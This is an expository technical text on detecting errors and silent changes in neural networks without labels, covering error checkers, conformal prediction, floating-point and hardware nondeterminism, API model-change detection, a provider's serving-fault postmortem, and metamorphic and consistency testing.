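SelfChecker++ caught 63.1% of errors and flagged 5.8% of correct answers, on average over 12 combinations. The original version averaged 60.6% and 2.0%. Both versions raise alarms in the same way, and their averages differ largely because the later paper added combinations, including the CIFAR-100 ConvNet, for which the tool flagged 73% of all answers.

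When Pinconschi and colleagues reran the original SelfChecker on the CIFAR-10 ConvNet, it caught 64% of errors and flagged 3% of correct answers, which roughly confirms the published result. SelfChecker needs access to the network's internals and representative training data. The main comparison for SelfChecker++ includes three other checkers but not plain softmax confidence, so it doesn't show whether the extra work is worthwhile.

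*Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate* (Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) presents ICOS, a checker that flags any answer that breaks a *likely invariant*, a rule that correct answers should rarely break. People write some of these rules from knowledge of the setting, such as that a camera pointed at a garden never shows an aeroplane. A decision tree learns others from the training images, such as which pixels are usually dark in a 7. A third group comes from patterns in the network's class probabilities when its answers are right.

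Guerriero and colleagues compared ICOS with SelfChecker on three networks per dataset. The ranges cover the three networks:

| | ICOS: errors caught | ICOS: right answers flagged | SelfChecker: errors caught | SelfChecker: right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76–78% | under 1% | 72–84% | 0.5–10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61–69% | 22–29% | 79–83% | 25–35% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 78–84% | 36–46% | 81–84% | 26–45% |
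| CIFAR-100 | 78–82% | 22–28% | 87–89% | 19–31% |

ICOS had an advantage in this test because its handwritten rules depended on the operator already knowing something about the right answer, such as whether a CIFAR-10 image showed an animal. Without those rules, it caught only 13% of the errors on MNIST, but 58% on CIFAR-10 and about 70% on the other two datasets.

SelfChecker flagged at least 25% of right answers on CIFAR-10 here, compared with 2% or less in the tests of SelfChecker++. The networks here were less accurate (63% to 70%, compared with 80% to 92%) and were trained on fewer images. A checker's published false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another network.

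### Why most flags can be false

Wrong answers, like harmful shifts, can be so rare that most alarms are false, even with a good checker. Suppose a network has a 5% error rate, and a checker catches 80% of its errors but also flags 10% of its right answers. Out of 10,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Right | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

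Of the 1,350 flagged answers, 400, or about 30%, are wrong. If the network's error rate drops to 1% and the checker stays the same, that share falls to 7.5%.

The flags can still be useful. Someone who reviews the 1,350 flagged answers finds 400 errors, whereas the same number of randomly chosen answers would contain about 68. Correcting those 400 errors lowers the overall error rate from 5% to 1%. But a system that automatically rejected every flagged answer would discard more than two right answers for each wrong one.

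Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues got similar results on DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images. SelfChecker++ caught 99% of the abnormal steering decisions but also flagged 9.4% of the normal ones. Judging from their figures, about 4.5% of the decisions were abnormal, so only about a third of the alarms were for abnormal decisions.

### Sets of possible answers

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of classes instead of a single answer, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the correct one. The operator needs n labelled cases that were not used in training. For each case, the operator calculates 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class, so a high value means a bad prediction. If α is the permitted share of misses, the cut-off q is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the values are sorted from lowest to highest. The set for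 a live input then contains every class for which

1 − p(class) ≤ q

With 99 labelled cases and α = 10%, q is the 90th lowest value. If q is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 15%. An image that the network rates as 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% fox gets the set {cat, dog}.

The guarantee requires the live case to be *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, meaning every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The live case's value is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. The guarantee holds however inaccurate or badly calibrated the network is, although a poor network tends to produce larger sets.

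An operator can flag every input whose prediction set contains more than one class, but a 90% coverage guarantee applies to all inputs together, so more than 10% of the unflagged answers can be wrong. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets contain a single class and 80 of those are wrong, while 20 of the 400 larger sets miss the correct class. Overall coverage is 90%, but about 13% of the unflagged answers are wrong.

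Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because live cases are no longer exchangeable with the labelled ones. For example, the sets might contain the right class for 95% of day images and 45% of night images. If 90% of the labelled images are day images, coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If half the live images are night images, coverage falls to 70%, and the drop can't be detected from the sets alone.

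Under covariate shift, the operator can restore the guarantee by giving each labelled case an importance weight when calculating q, subject to the usual limitations of importance weighting. If live labels keep arriving, the operator can instead enlarge the sets after each miss and shrink them slightly after each success. This keeps long-run coverage near the target under any kind of shift, but doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular answer.

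## Why does the same network give different outputs for the same input?

A trained network is a fixed calculation, so running it twice on the same input should give the same output. But the outputs can differ for four reasons. Software that generates text often picks each word partly at random. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can differ between runs. A fault may alter the network or its inputs on the way from the developer to the user. And a company that offers a model online can replace it without telling its customers. After a fault or a replacement, the held-out score was measured on a different system from the one in use, even if the live inputs haven't drifted.

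### Random sampling

To generate text, software turns a language model's scores z for the possible next tokens into probabilities. It uses a version of the softmax function that includes a setting called the *temperature*, T:

p(token i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ e^(z_k / T)

The software then draws a token at random. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at a temperature of 0.5. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. Image classifiers normally pick the class with the highest score too, so random sampling doesn't affect them.

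An examiner who wants repeatable answers from a language model would set the temperature to zero, but on most public interfaces the answers still vary because of rounding.

### Rounding

Computers store most of a network's numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. The computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With one significant digit, for example, (7 + 4) − 5 comes to 5, because 11 rounds to 10, while 7 + (4 − 5) comes to 6 (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023, *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*).

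The order in which a computer adds numbers can change a network's output, because the computer rounds each sum. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits, the score for "dog" is 12.4, and the score for "cat" is the sum of 12.3 and four terms of 0.04. If the computer adds the small terms to 12.3 one at a time, 12.34 rounds back to 12.3 each time, and the network outputs "dog". If it adds the small terms together first, it gets 0.16, and 12.3 + 0.16 rounds to 12.5, so the network outputs "cat".

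Rounding could change the answer only because the exact scores, 12.46 and 12.4, are so close. If rounding moves each score by at most e, it can change the answer only if the exact top two scores are within 2e of each other.

Real networks keep more digits and add up much longer lists of numbers. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven digits, while bf16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, keeps only two or three. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

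### Why temperature zero isn't enough

The routines language models normally use to produce text add numbers in a fixed order, and a graphics chip (GPU) that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines therefore rejects a common explanation for why these models' outputs vary, which is that a GPU works on many parts of a sum at once and adds them in whatever order they finish.

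The order in which numbers are added depends on how many requests the server is processing together. With a large batch of requests, each core of the chip can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts, which changes the order of addition and can change the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the rounding looks random to any one user. A calculation is *batch-invariant* if the result for one request doesn't depend on the size of the batch. Most software that runs language models isn't batch-invariant.

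Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a public language model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per response. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Both are true, but a model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it, so the two groups were continuing different texts from that point. The most common complete answer appeared only 78 times, so most of the 992 must have split at later tokens. Longer answers are more likely to split. If two runs had a 0.1% chance of splitting at each token, they would match over 100 tokens 90% of the time, but over 1,000 tokens only 37% of the time.

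Software can avoid this problem by adding the numbers in the same order for every batch size. For long inputs, for example, it can split a sum into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces, so 1,000 items always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With such routines, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server was slower. A smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Thinking Machines had put little effort into speed, so the slowdown could probably be reduced further.

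Batch invariance makes answers repeatable only on the same type of chip with the same software version.

### Different machines

Schlögl and colleagues ran small image classifiers on 75 combinations of processor, core count and memory, 64 of them without a GPU. For the same network and image, they got up to 26 different sets of class probabilities.

Each CPU always repeated its own results, but different CPUs gave different results because newer ones add more numbers at a time and those with more cores divide the work into more parts. On GPUs, 39 of the 99 outputs checked were not repeatable. On one GPU, 33 runs of the same network on the same image gave four different outputs. Before processing the first image, the software times several methods for the same calculation and keeps the fastest. It times each one only once, so which method it keeps can depend on what else the computer is doing.

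These differences in output rarely changed the predicted class, so accuracy on a test set doesn't reveal them. Natural images seldom fall between the decision boundaries of two machines, but the same team had shown earlier that an attacker can search for images that do.

Larger differences usually come from errors in the software for a particular chip. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared AI chips from five vendors. They cut up about 4,000 real models, recombined the pieces into 100,000 artificial ones and ran these on random inputs. They counted two outputs a and b as different if any of their numbers differed by more than 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |b|. Among the 87,840 models that ran on every chip, outputs differed from NVIDIA's for 0.2% on AMD, 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Huawei and 14.1% on a Mac.

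The percentages are a poor guide to how often a real model would go wrong, because the test models were random combinations of parts and the inputs were meaningless. But some of the faults could affect real models too. On the Mac, a common operation that adds a border of elements around a table corrupted the existing data when the added border was too large. Another operation turned NaN, the marker for an invalid result, into zero, which hides the error from later steps. About 1,700 fewer models stopped with an out-of-range error on AMD than on NVIDIA, and many of the models that stopped on NVIDIA ran on AMD and gave plausible-looking outputs.

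### Conversion, compression and preprocessing

Developers often train a network with one software library and deploy it with another, for example on a phone. *A Differential Testing Framework to Evaluate Image Recognition Model Robustness* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) presents DeltaNN, a tool that converts networks between four libraries and compares their outputs. The June 2023 version of the paper reports that conversion changed up to 72% of the predicted classes on ImageNet images, while changing the chip or the compiler settings changed none.

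Louloudakis and colleagues traced the changed answers to small differences in the weights, which they think may come from rounding during conversion. Rounding alone seems unlikely to explain the worst case, because it hardly ever changed the predicted class in the 75-platform experiment.

A library can also implement a formula incorrectly. In *CRADLE*, Pham, Lutellier and colleagues (2019) ran 30 trained networks through Keras, which can pass its calculations to any of three other libraries, and found 12 bugs. One was in batch normalisation, a step that rescales numbers by their variance. This step should divide by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant, but one version divided by (√variance) + ε. With a variance of 0.0001 and ε = 0.001, the divisor should be 0.033 but is 0.011, which makes the result about three times as large as it should be. Because of this bug, a network that had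 correctly recognised a petri dish classified it as an analogue clock. The same network gave inconsistent classifications for 580 of 5,000 ImageNet images.

A network's accuracy can stay the same even when many of its answers change. The batch normalisation bug also affected a network that identifies dog breeds. That network was 29.9% accurate with both the correct and the faulty library, but its answers for individual photographs differed between the two. Comparing accuracy missed 35 of the 340 inconsistencies that Pham and colleagues found by comparing results image by image.

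Compression deliberately changes a network. One form of compression, *quantization*, stores each weight with fewer digits, so a weight of 0.137 might become 0.15. The compressed network is smaller and faster, but it performs a different calculation, so its developer needs to count changed answers as well as compare average scores.

In a *training-serving mismatch*, the network is intact but the live software prepares inputs differently from the training software. The training code might scale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, while a phone app leaves them unscaled or swaps the red and blue channels. The network still gives an answer, usually with no error message.

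To check for a mismatch, an operator can save some raw live inputs with the numbers the network received, run the raw inputs through the training preprocessing code, and compare the results with the saved numbers. They should match exactly apart from rounding, so a single larger discrepancy shows a fault. The raw inputs must date from the moment of the prediction. If a customer's bank balance has changed since then, the comparison will show a mismatch that didn't exist.

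### Replaying inputs and comparing layers

An operator can find many of these faults with a *replay test*, which means storing a fixed set of inputs with the network's outputs and running the set again after every change to the weights, software or hardware. The test needs no labels, and drift in the live data can't cause a difference because the inputs stay the same. If a fault changes 1% of answers, a random set of 300 inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one whose answer changes.

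The outputs won't match to the last digit, so the operator has to decide how large a difference to allow. Pham and colleagues found that no single threshold suits all networks. A fall in confidence from 95% to 80% seldom changes a simple digit classifier's answer, while a fall from 60% to 45% may change which move a Go-playing network chooses. Running each input several times before the change shows how much variation is normal for that network.

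Comparing whole texts generated by a language model is less useful, because a harmless rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it. If the interface provides probabilities, the operator can run the model twice on a stored text and compare the probabilities it gives each token. Because the text is fixed, a difference at one token doesn't change the tokens that follow.

A replay test shows that something has changed, but not where. *Differential testing* runs the same network in two implementations, such as the original library and the converted version, and looks for disagreements. Pham and colleagues compare the two layer by layer. For each layer they calculate the average difference between the two outputs, d_out, and the largest such difference among the layer's inputs, d_in. The layer's contribution is

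R = (d_out − d_in) / (d_in + 0.0000001)

If a difference of 0.00001 enters a layer and a difference of 0.02 leaves it, R is about 2,000. If the next layer increases the difference to 0.03, its R is only 0.5. The fault is probably in the first layer, even though the difference is larger after the second.

This method ranked the layers usefully for all 104 distinct inconsistencies the team found, which they traced by hand to seven bugs. For four of the bugs, the first layer it highlighted was the one the library's developers later corrected. The process usually took less than five minutes of computing time, plus one to two hours of manual work per bug.

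Differential testing can't find a bug that two implementations share, because their outputs will agree. A disagreement also doesn't show which implementation is faulty. In one case, the faulty library happened to label a photograph of bananas correctly, while the library without the fault labeled it a tennis ball.

### Has the provider changed the model?

Customers of an online language model can't inspect its weights or compare its layers. Providers often let them choose a fixed version by name, but according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), outsiders rarely check that this version stays the same. The provider might train the model further, quantize it, replace it with a smaller one or alter the hidden instructions it receives. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the model hasn't changed, and weighs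 false alarms and missed changes against the cost of the queries.

Detecting a small change in a model from its answers alone can take many queries. Suppose a model begins its answer to a question with "Yes" 70% of the time, and an update lowers this to 69%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, a customer would need about 33,000 answers before the update and as many after it. If the interface gives the probability of "Yes", about ten readings before and ten after may be enough, provided that the logarithm of the probability varies by only about 0.01 between readings. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses these probabilities, with simple statistics to allow for the variation caused by rounding. It reports that the method can detect a single step of further training at a fraction of the cost of two earlier methods.

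If the interface provides only text, a customer can detect an update with fewer queries by choosing questions for which the two most likely first tokens are nearly tied. Suppose an update moves their scores apart by 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the share of answers that start with the higher-scoring token rises from 50% to 55%, and detecting this takes about 1,600 answers from before the update and 1,600 from after. At a temperature of 0.1, the share rises from 50% to 88%, and about 20 from each period are enough. Rounding also affects near-ties more than other questions, so the customer should collect the earlier answers at various times of day, when the server has different loads.

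*You've Changed* (2025) estimates the probability that a model has changed by comparing the style of its texts, using features such as the number of words, the share of words with more than six letters and how predictable the text is to another language model. The method can also detect a change in the proportion of text written by each of two models, which might happen if a provider sent some requests to a cheaper model.

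Like ordinary drift alarms, all these tests detect change, not harm, and a fault in the server can look like a new model.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Effect |
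|---|---|---|---|
| Servers set up for very long inputs received ordinary requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
| Wrong settings on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Faulty search for the most likely tokens | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The most likely token sometimes went missing |

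The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others saw none.

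The third fault began with rounding. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most likely, and the software sometimes dropped that token altogether. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In August they fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the most likely tokens, and this search returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same question could therefore get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Whether the bug appeared also depended on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

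Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, spot checks and a trial on a small group of users. It says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. The first fault would also have been hard to detect because it affected so few requests. If misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than others, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average score by only 0.16 points, far less than the 1.4-point margin of error of a 10,000-question test. Misrouting 16% of requests would lower it by 3.2 points, but only a test run on the live servers at the time could have measured that drop.

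The complaints were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's change. It opened an investigation in late August because the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Users' specific examples helped it tell the faults apart. For the token search, the engineers wrote a small differential test, a short program that reproduced the error on TPUs but gave correct results on CPUs.

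Between 2 and 12 September, the company reversed the changes behind the second and third faults and began to correct the routing. It replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which was slightly slower, and added a test for unexpected characters. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. This account is the company's own and doesn't include how much worse the affected answers were. Anthropic denies ever lowering a model's quality because of demand, but a customer who saw only the answers could not have distinguished these faults from a deliberate change of model.

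## How do related inputs expose errors when the right answer is unknown?

A network has made an error if it gives conflicting answers to the same question, or different answers to two inputs that must have the same answer. An examiner can detect this without knowing the right answer. For example, mirroring a photograph doesn't change which animal it shows, so a network that labels the original "husky" and the mirror image "wolf" is wrong about at least one of them, even if the examiner can't tell which.

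Counting these contradictions gives a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose an examiner tests 1,000 pairs of inputs and the two answers contradict each other in 120 of them. Each of those pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 120 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, or 6%. In general,

error rate over all the answers ≥ (share of pairs with a real violation) / 2

If a rule links k answers instead of two, the limit is the violation rate divided by k. The limit must also account for sampling error. With 1,000 pairs, the true contradiction rate could be as low as 7.7% by Hoeffding's inequality, so the limit falls to just under 4%.

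The true error rate can be far higher, because both answers in any of the other 880 pairs may be wrong in the same way. The limit applies to original and altered inputs combined, so the network's error rate on ordinary photographs could be zero if all its mistakes were on mirrored ones.

### Metamorphic relations

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces this idea to a 1998 report on testing ordinary software by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, who called it *metamorphic testing*. A programmer may not know the square of a long number x, but knows that −x must have the same square. A metamorphic relation has the form

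R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

where f is the program. If the inputs are related in the way R_in describes, the outputs must be related in the way R_out describes. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, set out the usual steps. The tester picks a source input, alters it to make a follow-up input, runs the program on both and checks the outputs against the relation. One relation can check any number of unlabelled inputs.

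Many relations require the output to stay the same, for example when someone rephrases a question. Monotonic relations require it to move in one direction or not at all. For example, a model's forecast of the men's 100-metre world record for 2036 shouldn't be slower than its forecast for 2028. Other relations come from logic, such as the rule that a team can't be more likely to win a tournament than to reach the final.

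### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied such relations to tasks where people can't easily label the outputs. One task was rating chess positions with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change the correct rating, but Leela's ratings differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. If two ratings that should be equal differ by 0.5, at least one is off by 0.25 or more.

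Playing the move that Leela recommends shouldn't change its rating of a position much either. In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but its estimate fell to 0% after the move, which allowed White to checkmate. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for positions that cause failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. Failures found this way prove that errors exist, but their frequency doesn't show how often ordinary positions cause them.

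For forecasts, the team used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong:

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rephrased questions get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of totals and records move only in the possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
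| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The team then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. This reduced strong negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The paraphrase test had only 104 questions, so the rise could be due to chance, but consistency across paraphrases clearly didn't improve as it did for negation.

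The team also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, and then asked about ten versions of each suspect with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. Those two decisions can't both be right, whether or not the suspect deserved bail. The result is a weak measure of the error rate, however, because the model made 11 decisions per suspect, so 78 errors would be less than 0.5% of the total.

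### Betting against a forecaster

Violations of different rules are hard to compare by severity. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts them on one scale by calculating *arbitrage*, the guaranteed profit a bettor could make by betting against the model.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, and treats these as fair prices for bets that pay 1. A bettor sells the model both bets for 1.10. Exactly one bet pays out, so the bettor keeps 0.10 whatever happens. The true probabilities add up to 1, so the model's two errors must total at least 0.1.

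By this measure, probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are just as inconsistent, because their sum is also 0.1 away from 1. Paleka and colleagues consider that misleading and use a *logarithmic market* instead, which gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Moving the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. In the first example, the bettor does best by moving the prices from 0.6 and 0.5 to about 0.55 and 0.45, and earns about 0.01 either way. For an event with probability a and a negation with probability b, the guaranteed profit is

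−2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

The profit is 0.010 when the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, but 0.057 when they are 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count any profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini violated the negation rule for more than half of the questions.

They then tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using questions with known outcomes and forecasters built on eight language models. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A positive correlation in this table means that the more consistent forecasters were more accurate:

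| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |

The correlations for the conditional check may be high because a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Part of the correlation also arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on the MMLU exam also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The correlations compare whole forecasters, so they don't show which of one model's answers are wrong. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy a check didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

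Later models still give inconsistent probabilities. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search, asking it each question separately. The average squared error on the negation rule was 0.047, meaning the probabilities of an event and its negation typically missed summing to 1 by about 22 percentage points. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), by contrast, describes most of the models it tested as reliable on mutually exclusive and nested events.

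Yuan and colleagues also compared ways to repair the forecasts. One baseline, a language model without extra training, removed every measured violation but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set also removed every violation and improved the score by 2.8%. The most accurate method trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind several related forecasts and revise them. It improved the score by 9.3% but removed only 82% to 90% of the inconsistency.

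Training a model to forecast better can make one kind of inconsistency worse. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), this training reduced a small model's arbitrage violations by 15% overall but increased its negation violations by 46%.

### Half a million tests on text

Metamorphic testing is harder when the inputs and outputs are ordinary language. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier papers and used 36 of them to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence follows from another, rated sentiment and identified how two things in a text are related. Across 561,267 tests, the outputs violated the relation being tested an average of 18% of the time. The rate was 12% for answering questions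 and 32% for identifying how two things are related.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o was instructed to answer a question using only a given passage. The passage stated only that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question was which features glaciers form. GPT-4o correctly replied "unknown", but changed its answer to "cirque" when the text contained extra spaces. The testing program could detect the error without knowing the right answer, because the two replies differed.

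The researchers inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real errors. Most of the false alarms came from the alteration to the input, for example when a program that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into the unrecognisable "apitpul". Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review shouldn't change a verdict of "positive", but it might rightly raise a numerical score.

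Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. The program compared texts by a similarity score, which often treated "unknown" and replies with the same meaning as different answers. Some questions also had several right answers. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. Ordinary software mostly avoids these problems, because −x is exactly the negative of x and two numbers are either equal or not. In the language tests, false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, so an operator needs to check a sample of the violations flagged in their own tests before relying on the count.

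If 62% of the violations are real, about 11% of the tests exposed an error, so at least 5.6% of the answers were wrong. These estimates are rough because the researchers inspected the same number of violations from each combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how common violations were in each. The error rate is much higher when answers are judged by the datasets' own labels. By that measure, the original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, although the same unreliable text comparison inflates this figure. Only about a quarter of those wrong answers led to a violation. When a test found no violation, the original answer was still wrong about a third of the time.

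The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models that they call state of the art, using relations from formal logic to avoid changing the meaning by accident. They write each premise as a logical formula, change it into an equivalent formula and translate the result back into English, so only the translation can change the meaning. "All birds can fly", for example, becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Swapping words directly is riskier. Replacing "car" with "vehicle" in "My car has four wheels", for instance, removes the implication that the speaker has a car.

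Zhou and colleagues tested models on 3,091 pairs of original and rewritten problems and found many errors that scoring against labels had missed. Their check of a sample suggests that few of the reported violations were false alarms. The models were especially sensitive to changes to the formulas' symbols and to the conclusion. Adding worked examples with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt helped only partly.

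Even a relation with many false alarms can help compare versions of a system. Terragni suggests running the same tests whenever the model or its prompt changes and checking whether the failure rate rises or falls.

### Ruling out random variation

A language model that picks its words partly at random can contradict itself even if the rewording has no effect. At least one of the two answers is wrong, so the lower limit on the error rate still holds. Taking the most common answer from several runs can remove random mistakes, but not mistakes caused by the wording.

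An examiner can run both versions of a single pair several times to check whether chance explains the different answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" in nine of ten runs with the original wording but only three of ten with the new one. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the counts were nine and seven, the p-value would be 0.58, and chance could easily explain the difference. An examiner who tests many pairs needs a stricter threshold, such as one set by the Bonferroni correction.

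Estimating the overall effect of rewording takes fewer queries. The examiner asks 1,000 questions twice in the same words, and another random 1,000 once in each of two wordings. If the answers differ for 6% of the identical pairs and 15% of the reworded pairs, rewording adds nine percentage points, plus or minus 2.7.

In published tests, randomness explains some of the violations but not most. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same forecasting question four times, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong paraphrase violations. Yuan and colleagues averaged GPT-5.1's forecasts over ten runs, which reduced violations by 42% to 53%. If independent noise were the only cause, averaging should have reduced them by at least 68%.

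Cho and colleagues ran 99,099 failing tests nine more times. The violation occurred in at least six of the ten runs for 62% of the tests, and in all ten for 28%. However, a violation that recurs isn't necessarily a real error. Among the violations they had inspected, 21% of the real errors recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad alteration. For example, if a spelling mistake makes a question unreadable, a different answer isn't an error, even if it occurs in every run.

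### Checks on live traffic

Some live inputs, such as successive frames of a video, are already related, so the operator doesn't have to alter anything. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes *model assertions*, short programs that check a network's outputs for patterns that probably indicate an error. The "flicker" assertion flags an object that the network detects in one frame, misses in the next and detects again in the one after, since a real object such as a car doesn't vanish for a thirtieth of a second. The "multibox" assertion flags several overlapping boxes around what is probably a single object.

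Assertions require no labels and no extra runs of the network, but someone has to write them for each task, and whether they work depends on the data. The paper didn't use the flicker assertion on a dataset with only two frames per second, because objects can really appear or disappear in half a second. The assertion also can't catch a car that the network misses in every frame, because there is no flicker to detect.

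Questions to a language model are mostly unrelated, so the operator has to create the related outputs, usually by asking the same question again. *Semantic entropy*, a method from 2023, measures how much the meaning of the answers varies:

1. Ask the model the same question several times at a temperature above zero.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Another language model can judge this.
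3. Calculate −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

For example, a model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times might answer "Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" twice, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" twice. The first two wordings mean the same thing, so grouping the answers by meaning gives groups of 50%, 30% and 20%, with an entropy of 1.03. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. The operator flags questions with an entropy above a chosen threshold.

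Grouping answers by meaning avoids the problem that alternative wordings cause for token probabilities, but it can put correct answers into different groups. For example, "April 1912" and "1912" are grouped separately because only the first implies the second.

### Consistent but wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a network can be consistent and still wrong. A network that labels every photograph "cat" passes every test that requires the label to stay the same. Relations that require the output to change would catch it. For example, adding "not" to a statement should usually reverse a judgement of whether it is true. But no set of relations can rule out a network whose errors satisfy all of them.

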